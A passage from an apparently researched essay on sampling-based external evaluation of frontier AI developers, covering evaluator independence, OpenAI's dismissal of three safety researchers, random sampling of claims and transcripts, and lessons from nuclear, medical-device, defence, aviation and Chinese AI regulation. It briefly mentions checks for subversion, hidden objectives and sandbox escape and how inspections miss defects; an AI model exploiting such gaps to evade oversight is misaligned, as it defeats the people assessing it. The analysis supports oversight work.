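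Evaluators' sources of funding differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. An evaluator with so much invested in a partnership may hesitate to publish a finding that could end it.

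Goodfire shows how quickly an evaluator's interests can become complicated. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A purchase would have violated the Forum's first condition. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. This rule covers personal interests but not the organisation's own need to be invited back.

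METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report shows that donations don't remove that need either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, because no uniform rules apply and the companies control access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors became more honest after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign qualified evaluators at random. For some subjects there might be only two or three qualified organisations to pick from, but the developer would no longer make the choice.

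### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual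 property. Wang said the message to remaining employees was that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to working with outside evaluators, as the letter urged.

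Each side's account rests mainly on its own statements, but the effect on evaluators may be similar whichever is accurate. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for being too helpful to an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, people whose work included talking to evaluators still lost their jobs for overstepping, and their colleagues will want to avoid any risk of doing the same. Either way, staff have reason to say less, which lowers *q* for any defect that evaluators could learn about only from them. Clear written rules on what employees may share would help, as would legal protection for those who follow them.

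### Why a good result says little about other claims

Embedded evaluators usually have a higher *q* than visiting inspectors, but neither Apollo nor METR has announced that it will choose what to examine at random. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims, and OpenAI's agreement with METR limits the first assessment to one training run. These choices are sensible because subversion and the largest run are very important. But because the parties chose these targets deliberately, a clean result does not support a statistical conclusion about anything else.

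Suppose 20 of the 400 claims in the invented safety case are defective. The table compares three examinations of 55 claims, using the approximate formula for the overall detection probability, *D*.

| Examination | Chance of finding at least one defect |
|---|---|
| Visiting inspector, random claims, *q* = 0.3 | 57% |
| Embedded evaluator, random claims, *q* = 0.6 | 82% |
| Embedded evaluator, agreed claims, *q* = 0.6 | 0% if none of the 20 is among them, 97% if four are |

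Embedding the evaluator raises the chance from 57 to 82 per cent if the claims are selected at random. If the developer helps to select them, nobody outside the company can tell where the true figure lies between the two extremes. The result can be poor even when the developer acts in good faith, because staff naturally propose subjects they have studied and documented well, where undiscovered mistakes are least likely.

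Four claims would have been too few even if they had been chosen at random. If evaluators drew four of the 400 claims at random and found all four sound, they could state with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 211 were defective. The comparison is a little unfair to Apollo, because each of its claims is far broader than a typical entry on the list and may depend on dozens of narrower ones. But a broad claim that is sound for one model and period can still be false for the next.

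### Adding a random draw

Embedded evaluators are better placed than visiting inspectors to do random sampling. They can use internal records to add items that the developer's safety case leaves out to the pool being sampled. They can also look at the original evidence on the day they select it, before anyone has time to improve it.

A team could reserve part of its time for examining the narrower claims. If each takes three person-days, 55 of them would take 165, about a third of the 500 person-days that six people have in four months. The team could spend the rest on the agreed claims and on following up suspicions.

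Records are easier to sample than claims. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR's reviewers found no misbehaviour in 3,000 randomly drawn transcripts, the rule of three would let them conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in a thousand, though only for misbehaviour they could recognise. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among the safeguards for their highest levels of assurance, but evaluators who can already search the logs could start sampling them now.

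Checking safeguards on randomly chosen days would partly address the complaint that inspections go out of date. If a developer switches off a safeguard on one day in ten, perhaps to speed up an experiment, evaluators who check it on 20 random days have an 88 per cent chance of catching it off. Embedded evaluators only have to keep the dates secret, while a visiting inspector would need to make 20 unannounced visits. Automated monitoring would be better still for safeguards that software can check.

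Evaluators could also choose interviewees at random. If 20 of 200 relevant employees know about a problem, 20 interviews have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only half of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about it is still 66 per cent. Evaluators can't calculate these chances if the developer selects the interviewees. Random selection also gives employees some cover, because those selected did not seek out the evaluators. They would still need freedom to speak without a manager present, and evaluators should keep a separate channel for anyone who wants to approach them.

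Developers will object that random sampling could select an item that contains a trade secret. They could keep the right to withhold items in a few narrow categories, provided that evaluators publish the number of refusals and count each one as a defect. They could then protect important secrets, but each refusal would make their safety case look weaker.

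## What happened where regulators sampled self-certified safety work

Regulators in several industries already let companies certify their own safety work, then inspect part of it themselves. Nuclear-material inspectors choose their samples at random, but inspectors in the six regimes compared here mostly use their own judgement. Records from these six regimes therefore cannot be used to test the sampling formulas, but they show what outside inspectors found and missed.

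### Construction criteria at the Vogtle nuclear plant

The closest match to the two-tier design comes from Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia. Its licence listed criteria that the finished plant had to meet before the operator, Southern Nuclear, could load fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these ITAAC, short for inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. One group requires a minimum distance between safety cables and other cables, so that a single fault cannot damage both. Southern Nuclear did the checks itself and sent the NRC a signed notice for each criterion.

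NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains how the agency tested these notices. The licence originally contained 875 criteria, but amendments merged or removed many, leaving 398. NRC staff read all 398 notices, but only to decide whether each gave enough information to support its conclusion. The agency selected about 37 per cent of the criteria, or roughly 147, for inspection to find out whether Southern Nuclear had done the work.

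The staff ranked most criteria by how much assurance an inspection would provide and selected those that scored at least 0.4. They initially added every criterion on security, emergency planning and parts of the design that the licence had left open. The NRC argues that this produced a sample diverse enough to represent all the criteria, but the sample was not random. A random draw of 147 criteria would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of eight defective ones. The ranking may have given a better chance, but nobody can calculate how much better.

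NRC inspectors had access to the plant itself. For one criterion on cable separation, they examined the raceways (the trays and conduits that carry the cables) as well as the installation records. Over the whole project, they made 121 findings at Unit 3. Of these, 64 concerned a particular criterion, and all 64 were of very low safety significance. Only two of the 121 were more serious, and both concerned cables.

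The NRC's special inspection report *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) explains how those two came about. In November and December 2020, Southern Nuclear's staff filed 57 reports about cable separation. In 26 cases, the company's quality-control inspectors had reviewed the finished installation and missed the defect. Workers had also corrected some faults without reporting them, so managers could not see a pattern. Southern Nuclear blamed a culture in which "standards were not being followed or enforced".

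Southern Nuclear issued a stop-work order in March 2021, and the NRC sent a special team in June. On 6 July, four days after the team's on-site inspection ended, the company extended its search to the wiring inside cabinets, the subject of one of the NRC's two serious findings. The episode shows that a company's own inspectors can repeatedly pass the same kind of defect, as they would if they shared a mistaken assumption. The July extension also suggests that outside inspectors can push a company to look further than it otherwise would. But Southern Nuclear discovered the original problem itself, so the episode is not evidence that the NRC's sample would have caught it.

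This depth of inspection took a lot of work. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) report in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* that directly inspecting Unit 3's criteria took 29 per cent more time than the planned 15,000 hours. That is about 19,350 hours, or 130 for each selected criterion, and it excludes other inspections, travel and report writing. Southern Nuclear's own count, given in Roberts's *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, was 143,000 hours for Vogtle's two new reactors by mid-2022. By comparison, six evaluators embedded for four months, as Apollo's will be at OpenAI, have about 4,000 hours in total.

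Nist and Lopez-Santiago, both NRC directors, found the list of preselected criteria too rigid. Whenever the construction schedule changed, inspectors had to track down the items on their list, and sometimes they were too late to see the work. The two directors recommend that inspectors choose from whatever safety-related work is under way. Inspectors of AI developers could do this and still select at random by drawing each week from the training runs and tests in progress.

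The NRC and Southern Nuclear also disagreed about what some criteria meant. Southern Nuclear thought that a criterion on access control required only checking how the barriers were arranged, but the NRC also wanted proof that they worked. Other criteria were needlessly exact. One required a coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, and a batch that measured 99.88 needed a special analysis. Another specified nitrogen for a test where compressed air would have worked just as well, so the company had to apply for a licence amendment. The NRC and Southern Nuclear had these disputes even though nuclear engineers have had detailed written standards for decades.

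The NRC could refuse approval, and it rejected notices that contained too little information. Southern Nuclear could not load fuel until the agency had found that every criterion was met. The agency made that finding on 3 August 2022, five days after the company's last notice. It could decide so quickly because inspectors had been inspecting the construction for ten years. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the agency obtained reasonable assurance of safety. But they were judging their own agency, and the findings are little evidence about the 63 per cent of criteria that the NRC had not selected for inspection.

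### How Britain's nuclear regulator samples a safety case

ONR samples arguments, which is harder than sampling a list of separate criteria like Vogtle's. A British operator writes the safety case, and its own reviewers and committees approve it before ONR completes an assessment. In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) tells ONR's inspectors that they will seldom need to assess a whole submission, or be able to. He advises them to review its highest-level claims and arguments, then concentrate on parts that are significant, new or uncertain, and take a few samples from less significant parts. He sets no minimum share to sample, but says that an inspector who is short of time should cover fewer subjects in the same depth.

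One recommended technique is the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector follows a narrow subject through several layers of references to its technical basis. For example, an inspector might start with the claim that a cooling pump is reliable enough, then check the calculation behind it and the test records behind the calculation. The inspector is in effect sampling a complete line of argument, chosen by judgement rather than at random. Dallas considers the technique very good at revealing weaknesses that run through the whole case.

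Dallas also advises inspectors to work out what a safety case should contain before they read much of it. This helps them notice omissions, which Dallas says are often the most serious shortcomings.

ONR also has a rule for attestations. If an operator's staff offer only a spoken assurance, the inspector should ask for evidence whenever the point is important to the judgement. If the whole case depends on the point, the operator has to supply evidence. The inspector may sometimes accept an assurance, for example when the case would stand without it, and should then record the name of the person who gave it. AI inspectors could adopt this rule unchanged.

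ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019) treats any significant fault that reaches the regulator as a sign of a wider problem, because the operator's own reviewers should have stopped it. ONR therefore expects the operator to fix both the fault and the process that let it through. The guide reports that ONR often finds unclear or inaccessible safety cases that the operator should have noticed. This is some evidence that a second review finds real defects, although an unclear document is much easier to spot than a false claim about a reactor. The guide also warns that operators who approve documents one at a time may never check whether the complete case fits together.

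Inspectors spend about half a day on site checking a typical site licence condition, according to ONR's *General Inspection Guide* (2024), though inspections of whole systems can take several days. They normally tell the operator in advance what they will examine, and the operator may suggest changes. This makes visits more efficient, but it means a good result mainly shows what the operator can achieve with notice. ONR uses unannounced visits to test whether the announced ones are representative.

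The three guides are good evidence of how an experienced regulator samples an argument. They set out what inspectors should do but do not count the defects that inspectors found or missed, so they provide hardly any evidence of how often the regulator reaches the right answer. The Nimrod aircraft was lost even though its safety case had also been independently assessed.

### Technical files for medical devices

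European medical-device rules come closest to a fixed sampling rate. Manufacturers prepare a technical file for every device, setting out its design, its risks and the evidence that it is safe and works. For medium-risk products, such as hearing aids and many laboratory tests, a notified body reviews only some of the files. European governments authorise these bodies to certify products, and manufacturers choose and pay them.

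The rates come from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019). Before issuing a certificate, the notified body reviews the file of at least one device from each category or group of similar devices. It should then review 15 per cent of the devices in each group over the life of the certificate (five years at most), with at least one review every year. The guidance allowed as little as 5 per cent for the first round of certificates. According to QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*, a 2024 revision changed only the footnote about this lower rate. MedTech Europe (2025), which represents manufacturers, confirmed that notified bodies could still use the 5 per cent rate.

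Reviewers choose files according to risk, novelty and the results of earlier reviews, and must document their reasons. They examine each chosen file as thoroughly as they would for the riskiest devices. The Group excludes some products from sampling, including tests that patients use on themselves and most implants in the upper medium-risk class. The notified body reviews every file for those products.

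Suppose a group contains 40 devices and four of their files have serious defects. If reviewers chose at random and recognised every defect, a 15 per cent sample of six files would have a 49 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and a 5 per cent sample of two files would have a 19 per cent chance. Reviewers who know which devices are risky should do better. But under the guidance, a notified body should not normally return to a file while others in the certificate remain unsampled, so once a file has passed, the manufacturer can expect no further review of it for years unless a safety problem appears.

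A file review is also worth little if the file does not describe the product on sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The notified body had relied on documents and announced visits. Breast implants were in the highest risk class, so sampling of files was not to blame. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that the rules in force at the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to make unannounced visits or examine the devices. Current rules require unannounced audits.

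The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (December 2025) argued that duties such as file sampling were not always proportionate to risk, and that unannounced audits on a fixed schedule added little for companies that consistently complied. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's accompanying proposal would reduce the review of medium-risk devices to one representative file per category or group, which in the example would be one file out of 40.

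Germany's TÜV Association responded in *Sampling* that systematic assessment would no longer be possible. Its members include notified bodies, so they have an interest in more reviews. The association proposed sampling 15 per cent of files in the first three years and then varying the rate between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on the manufacturer's performance. To choose between the two proposals, legislators would need to know how many serious defects remain in unsampled files, which cannot be worked out from the percentage of files reviewed.

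### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors are the clearest example of a gap between self-assessment and outside assessment. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At first the government largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General published an audit of a small group of contractors, chosen by judgement rather than at random. The audit found that these contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

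From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. The maximum score is 110, for meeting every requirement. Contractors lose one, three or five points for most requirements they do not meet, and the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors then checked some contractors, either by reviewing documents or by examining their security measures in more depth. They chose contractors based on the importance of the programme and the sensitivity of the information. At this stage, contractors needed a recent score on record, but there was no general minimum score.

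In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104. The following year a consultant it had hired calculated that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Justice Department announced these facts in March 2025, when the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, so the government's sampling did not expose the false score. One extreme case does not reveal how accurate the other scores were, but it shows that a precise score is weak evidence when the company that calculated it could lose a contract.

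The Defense Department has since decided that self-scores plus selective checks are not enough for most of this work. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, outside assessors must certify most contractors that hold the sensitive information against all 110 requirements, normally every three years. The program's requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and under the department's rule, outside certification is due to become much more common in the phase that starts on 10 November 2026. Contractors can still assess themselves for less sensitive work.

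Under the new programme, assessors inspect every contractor instead of a sample, but contractors choose and pay their assessors. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors under that arrangement reported far fewer violations than there were. It is too early to know whether the new programme will avoid the same result.

### Aircraft that the manufacturer helps to certify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than accepting self-assessments by authorising some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays and manages them, while the FAA supervises their work and keeps some approvals for its own engineers. During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA eventually left most of the approval work to Boeing.

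Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, the company increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had spread the relevant information over several documents, and no single group of FAA staff had all of it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how MCAS worked. Those officials were responsible for training requirements.

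An inspector who sampled Boeing's certification documents one at a time could have found many of them acceptable, because the danger came from combining stronger software, a single sensor and an optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would react. The FAA had access to the aircraft, engineers and test flights, and it could have refused approval, but this did not help because its staff did not know what they needed to look at.

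In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to review the safety assumptions behind new and critical features before delegating their approval, and set penalties for managers who put pressure on the authorised employees. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA then audited Boeing's 737 MAX production, and The New York Times reported that the company had failed 33 of 89 checks. Inspectors could watch the work and examine the parts, so they found defects quickly once they looked.

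In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. The FAA inspects a large share of the aircraft, but on a predictable schedule. If Boeing can influence when an aircraft is ready, it could present the doubtful ones in its own weeks. Tossing a coin to decide who certifies each aircraft, after Boeing has declared it ready, would prevent this without adding any inspections.

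### China's safety assessment for generative AI

The nearest existing example for AI comes from China, where companies that offer a chatbot or similar service to the public must assess its safety and file the result with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025; English translation May 2026). Such standards are formally recommendations, but the compliance company Tech Jacks Solutions says they become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them.

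The sampling method goes back to a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* gives its definition of the pass rate, which is the share of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks. The list covers prohibited political content, discrimination and violations of privacy, among other things. The 2024 document set these minimum tests:

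| What the provider tests | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |
| Answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |

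Tech Jacks Solutions also lists a manual check of 4,000 items among the requirements of the 2025 standard.

If 4 per cent of the training data contained a listed risk, a sample of 4,000 items would usually estimate that share to within 0.6 percentage points. But the test only limits how common bad items are. A provider can pass with 160 of them in the sample, and at that rate a dataset of a billion items would contain 40 million.

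The provider also draws the sample itself. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft of the national standard, is written for providers that carry out their own assessments and also serves as a reference for the authorities. If 4.5 per cent of a provider's data were bad, slightly more than the limit, a single random draw of 4,000 items would pass about 7 per cent of the time. A provider that repeated the draw ten times and filed only the best result would have about an even chance of passing. Random selection prevents this only if somebody else controls the draw.

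The authorities also test models themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing companies' models with large batches of questions and reviewing their training data and safety procedures. An employee of one company said its model failed at first for unclear reasons and took months to be approved. Chinese officials can therefore see a model's answers directly and keep it off the market. But the sample sizes in the standard apply to the provider's tests, and it is not clear how many questions officials ask or how they choose them.

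Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the translation, also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because competition is fierce and models are replaced quickly (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Even good enforcement would mainly confirm that services avoid forbidden content, not that their models lack hidden objectives or dangerous abilities.

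### The six regimes compared

| Regime | What the firm certifies | What outsiders inspect | Access | What came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle Unit 3 | 398 construction criteria | All notices on paper; about 37% of criteria selected for inspection by ranked value | Plant, records and staff | 121 findings, though the operator found the cable defects first |
| British nuclear safety cases | The whole safety case | No fixed share; mainly significant, new or uncertain parts | Documents, site and staff | Cases that are often unclear; no error rate |
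| European medical devices | A technical file for each device | One file per group, then 15% (minimum 5%) over up to five years, by risk and novelty | Full files and site audits | No error rate for unsampled files |
| US defence cybersecurity | A score against 110 requirements | Some contractors, by importance; now moving to outside certification | Documents, and security measures in deeper assessments | A score of 104 that should have been −142 |
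| Boeing 737 MAX | The design, much of it approved by Boeing staff for the FAA | The approvals that the FAA kept | Documents, engineers and aircraft | The FAA missed the danger of MCAS |
| Chinese generative AI | Pass rates for data and answers | Officials' own questions; number and selection unclear | Model answers, training data and procedures | At least one model failed at first |

Sampling may work best where the items are physical and separate, inspectors can examine them directly, and the regulator can credibly refuse approval. Vogtle met all three conditions, and its inspectors produced the longest list of specific findings. They also spent far more hours than most regulators could, which may explain the result as much as those conditions do.

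Whether an inspector can settle an item with a definite check seems to matter more than whether the item is physical. A login system isn't physical, but an assessor can test it by trying to get in without the second proof of identity. Separate items are easier to sample than an argument, as the contrast between Vogtle and ONR shows. But the 737 MAX was as physical as a reactor, and the FAA still missed a danger that came from how its parts worked together.

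The evidence more strongly supports giving inspectors access to the product itself. Reviewing a technical file could not reveal what was inside a breast implant, but FAA inspectors who watched Boeing's production found faults in a few weeks. However, the MCAS case shows that access helps only if someone on the inspector's side understands the whole system well enough to ask the right question.

The evidence on whether it helps for a regulator to be able to refuse approval is more mixed. Southern Nuclear could not load fuel without the NRC's approval, so it had a strong reason to repair what inspectors found. Defence contractors could keep a poor score, or an invented one, with much less risk. But Boeing's pilots deceived the FAA even though it could have refused to certify the 737 MAX.

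These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there are only six regimes, they differ in many other ways, and investigators study failures that kill people but not quiet successes. For the British, European and Chinese regimes, the evidence shows mostly that inspectors followed a procedure. Nobody has randomly sampled the items that passed unexamined and counted the defects, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. A regulator cannot know how much its sampling misses without such a check.

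### What is different about frontier AI

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can inspect them all, but it may find it harder to refuse approval. If one of about five developers cannot release its model, customers, investors and possibly the government will press for a quick decision. The regulator also learns more slowly what a normal defect looks like. Notified bodies review files from many manufacturers, so they can recognise a weak file partly by comparing it with others.

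AI models also change much faster than the products in the other regimes. The NRC had ten years to inspect one reactor, and a European notified body has up to five years to work through its sample of files. A review on either timetable would probably finish after an AI model had left the market. But inspectors can repeat a test on a model as often as they like, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot see the steel inside concrete that has already set.

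The weakest point is the lack of agreed standards. At Vogtle, the licence fixed the criteria before construction, and the two sides still argued over what some of them meant. Frontier developers write their own claims, and there is no accepted standard for how many failed attempts are enough to show that agents cannot escape a sandbox. An inspector and a developer could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the claim has a defect. The developer would usually settle that disagreement itself, because developers in the United States and the European Union do not need a regulator's approval to release a frontier model.

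## How much a clean inspection should raise confidence

A regulator that doesn't know how many defects its inspectors miss can still calculate what a clean inspection is worth under stated assumptions. Financial auditors plan their work with a calculation of this kind, the audit risk model. It concerns the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious misstatement, and PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines the parts of that risk. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone considers the company's own controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls neither prevent nor catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. In its usual form, the model multiplies them:

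audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For a safety case, inherent risk is the chance that the developer's draft contains a serious defect. Control risk is the chance that self-assessment leaves the defect in, and detection risk is 1 − *D*, the chance that the inspection finds nothing when defects remain. Audit risk is the product of the three. With an inherent risk of 60 per cent, a control risk of 50 per cent and a *D* of 0.95, it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent. These inputs, like those below, are illustrative.

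Auditors also use the model to work out how much detection risk to accept, which is less where misstatement is more likely. Suppose an inspector wants an audit risk of 1 per cent, recognises every defect, and is looking for eight defective claims among 400. The inspector has to examine 138 claims if self-assessment misses 50 per cent of defects, and 153 if it misses 80 per cent.

### Why the factors do not simply multiply

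Multiplying the chance of an error by the chance that each check misses it understates the risk that remains after a clean audit. *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework* (Kinney, 1984) illustrates this with an account that has a 25 per cent chance of a serious error. Three successive checks would miss such an error 30, 40 and 25 per cent of the time, so the chance that the account contains an error and passes is the product, 0.75 per cent. Someone reading a clean report wants to know what share of passing accounts contain an error, which is higher because some accounts fail. If sound accounts always pass, that share is 0.99 per cent. If the auditor's two checks raise false alarms in 5 and 10 per cent of cases, it is 1.16 per cent. The gap is much larger when errors are common. With a 75 per cent initial chance of error, the product is 2.3 per cent, but 8.3 per cent of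 passing accounts contain an error, even if sound accounts always pass.

More fundamentally, the model multiplies the separate risks as if they were independent. Kinney compared it to gun checks at Kansas City's airport. A security worker could estimate how many departing planes have a gun on board, but not how many passengers would bring guns without checks, because the worker has never seen the airport operate that way. Passengers also behave differently when they expect checks. Likewise, nobody can observe how carefully a developer would write a safety case if it expected no review, and the prospect of inspection may change what it writes.

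Auditors seem to know that inherent and control risk are linked. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to judge both risks in eight cases. Those who rated one risk higher tended to rate the other higher too, though this is evidence about auditors' judgement rather than about the risks themselves. Even so, *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from TSCPA, a state society of accountants, still describes the risk of misstatement as the product of the two. PCAOB says only that audit risk is "a function of" its components.

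Kinney preferred to judge inherent and control risk together, as a single probability that a serious error occurs and survives the company's own checks. He also noted that employees in a badly run company may document phony "prevention hits" to make a control look effective, so a company's record of the errors it has caught may be unreliable. A developer could similarly fill its self-assessment with trivial faults that it found and fixed.

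### The calculation for 400 claims

Suppose that the inspector follows Kinney's advice and puts the chance that a serious defect has survived self-assessment at 30 per cent. To keep the example simple, either all 400 claims are sound or eight are defective, and a sound safety case always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance of a serious defect after a clean inspection. If *p* is the chance beforehand,

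chance after a clean inspection = *p*(1 − *D*) / (*p*(1 − *D*) + 1 − *p*)

Of 1,000 such safety cases, 300 are defective and 700 are sound. With a *D* of 0.95, the inspector catches 285 of the defective ones and passes the other 15 along with the 700 sound ones. So 15 of the 715 that pass are defective, or about 2 per cent. The table gives the results for other starting points when the inspector examines 124 claims.

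| Inspection | 10% chance beforehand | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1, *D* = 0.95 | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |
| *q* = 0.6, *D* = 0.81 | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| *q* = 0.3, *D* = 0.54 | 5% | 16% | 41% |
| *q* = 0, *D* = 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A clean inspection roughly halves a 30 per cent risk if the inspector recognises 30 per cent of defects, but it does not change the risk if the inspector cannot recognise any, however long the report is. The initial estimate of risk matters as much as the inspection, since someone who already distrusts the developer can reasonably remain worried after a clean result that satisfies someone who trusts the developer.

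Defects outside the sampling frame reduce the confidence a clean inspection justifies more than a moderately low *q* does. If half of all serious defects lie outside the list of claims, an inspection with a *D* of 0.95 for listed defects finds only 47.5 per cent of all serious defects. The chance of a serious defect after a clean result is then 18 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Inspecting all 400 claims perfectly would still leave it at about 18 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from defects the list omits.

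False alarms also weaken a clean result, as in Kinney's example. If the inspector wrongly objects to half of all sound safety cases, the remaining risk at a *D* of 0.95 is 4 per cent.

These percentages are useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the answer most, and it would be a mistake to read any of them as a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that confidence in an assurance case (a safety case or a similar argument about security) cannot be reduced to a single number, and that assessors should also consider negative perspectives and remaining doubts. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), presents a method for calculating probabilistic confidence from the way a case breaks down its claims. The two positions are compatible if the number is only one of the things an assessor considers.

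### Two checks that share a flaw

The calculation bases *D* on inspectors' general ability to spot defects. But inspectors of a self-assessed safety case can find only the defects that the developer's staff missed, which are likely to be harder to spot.

Suppose half of all serious defects are easy to find and half are hard. Self-assessment misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 90 per cent of the hard ones, or 50 per cent overall. The inspection misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones, or 46 per cent overall, which matches a *D* of 0.54. Hard defects make up 90 per cent of those that self-assessment misses, so the inspection finds only about 25 per cent of the missed defects. A clean inspection leaves a 24 per cent chance of a serious defect, compared with 16 per cent if the two checks were independent.

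When inspectors rely on the developer's materials, their inspection repeats part of the self-assessment, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. If they use the developer's data, they will miss any test that nobody recorded. If they rerun an evaluation with the developer's grading software, a bug that marks dangerous answers as safe will affect both results. If they work from the developer's list of claims, they will miss anything it omits.

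Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much such a link can reduce confidence. They considered a safety system that must fail less often than once in a thousand demands. One line of evidence, or leg, is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the system meets its written specification. The oracle, which decides whether each test has passed, may overlook failures, and the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright then calculated the doubt, which is the probability that the system misses its reliability target even though both legs gave perfect results.

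In one example, the system passes 4,602 tests and the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the oracle, which judges whether each test was passed, is always right when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 0.022 per cent. If the oracle is always wrong in that case, the doubt is 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as high, even though the test results are the same.

The less extreme examples show the same pattern. The last column gives the product of the doubts from the separate legs, which would be the combined doubt if the legs were independent.

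| Flaws in specification and oracle | Proof only | Tests only | Both legs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide less often than by chance | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Coincide more often than by chance | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

The rows also differ in other assumptions, so the link does not explain the whole difference between them. Even in the favourable row, multiplication gives a figure less than a third of the true doubt. In the unfavourable row, adding the proof to the tests hardly helps. A self-assessment and an inspection that uses the developer's tools are probably closer to the unfavourable row.

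### When a perfect record is a bad sign

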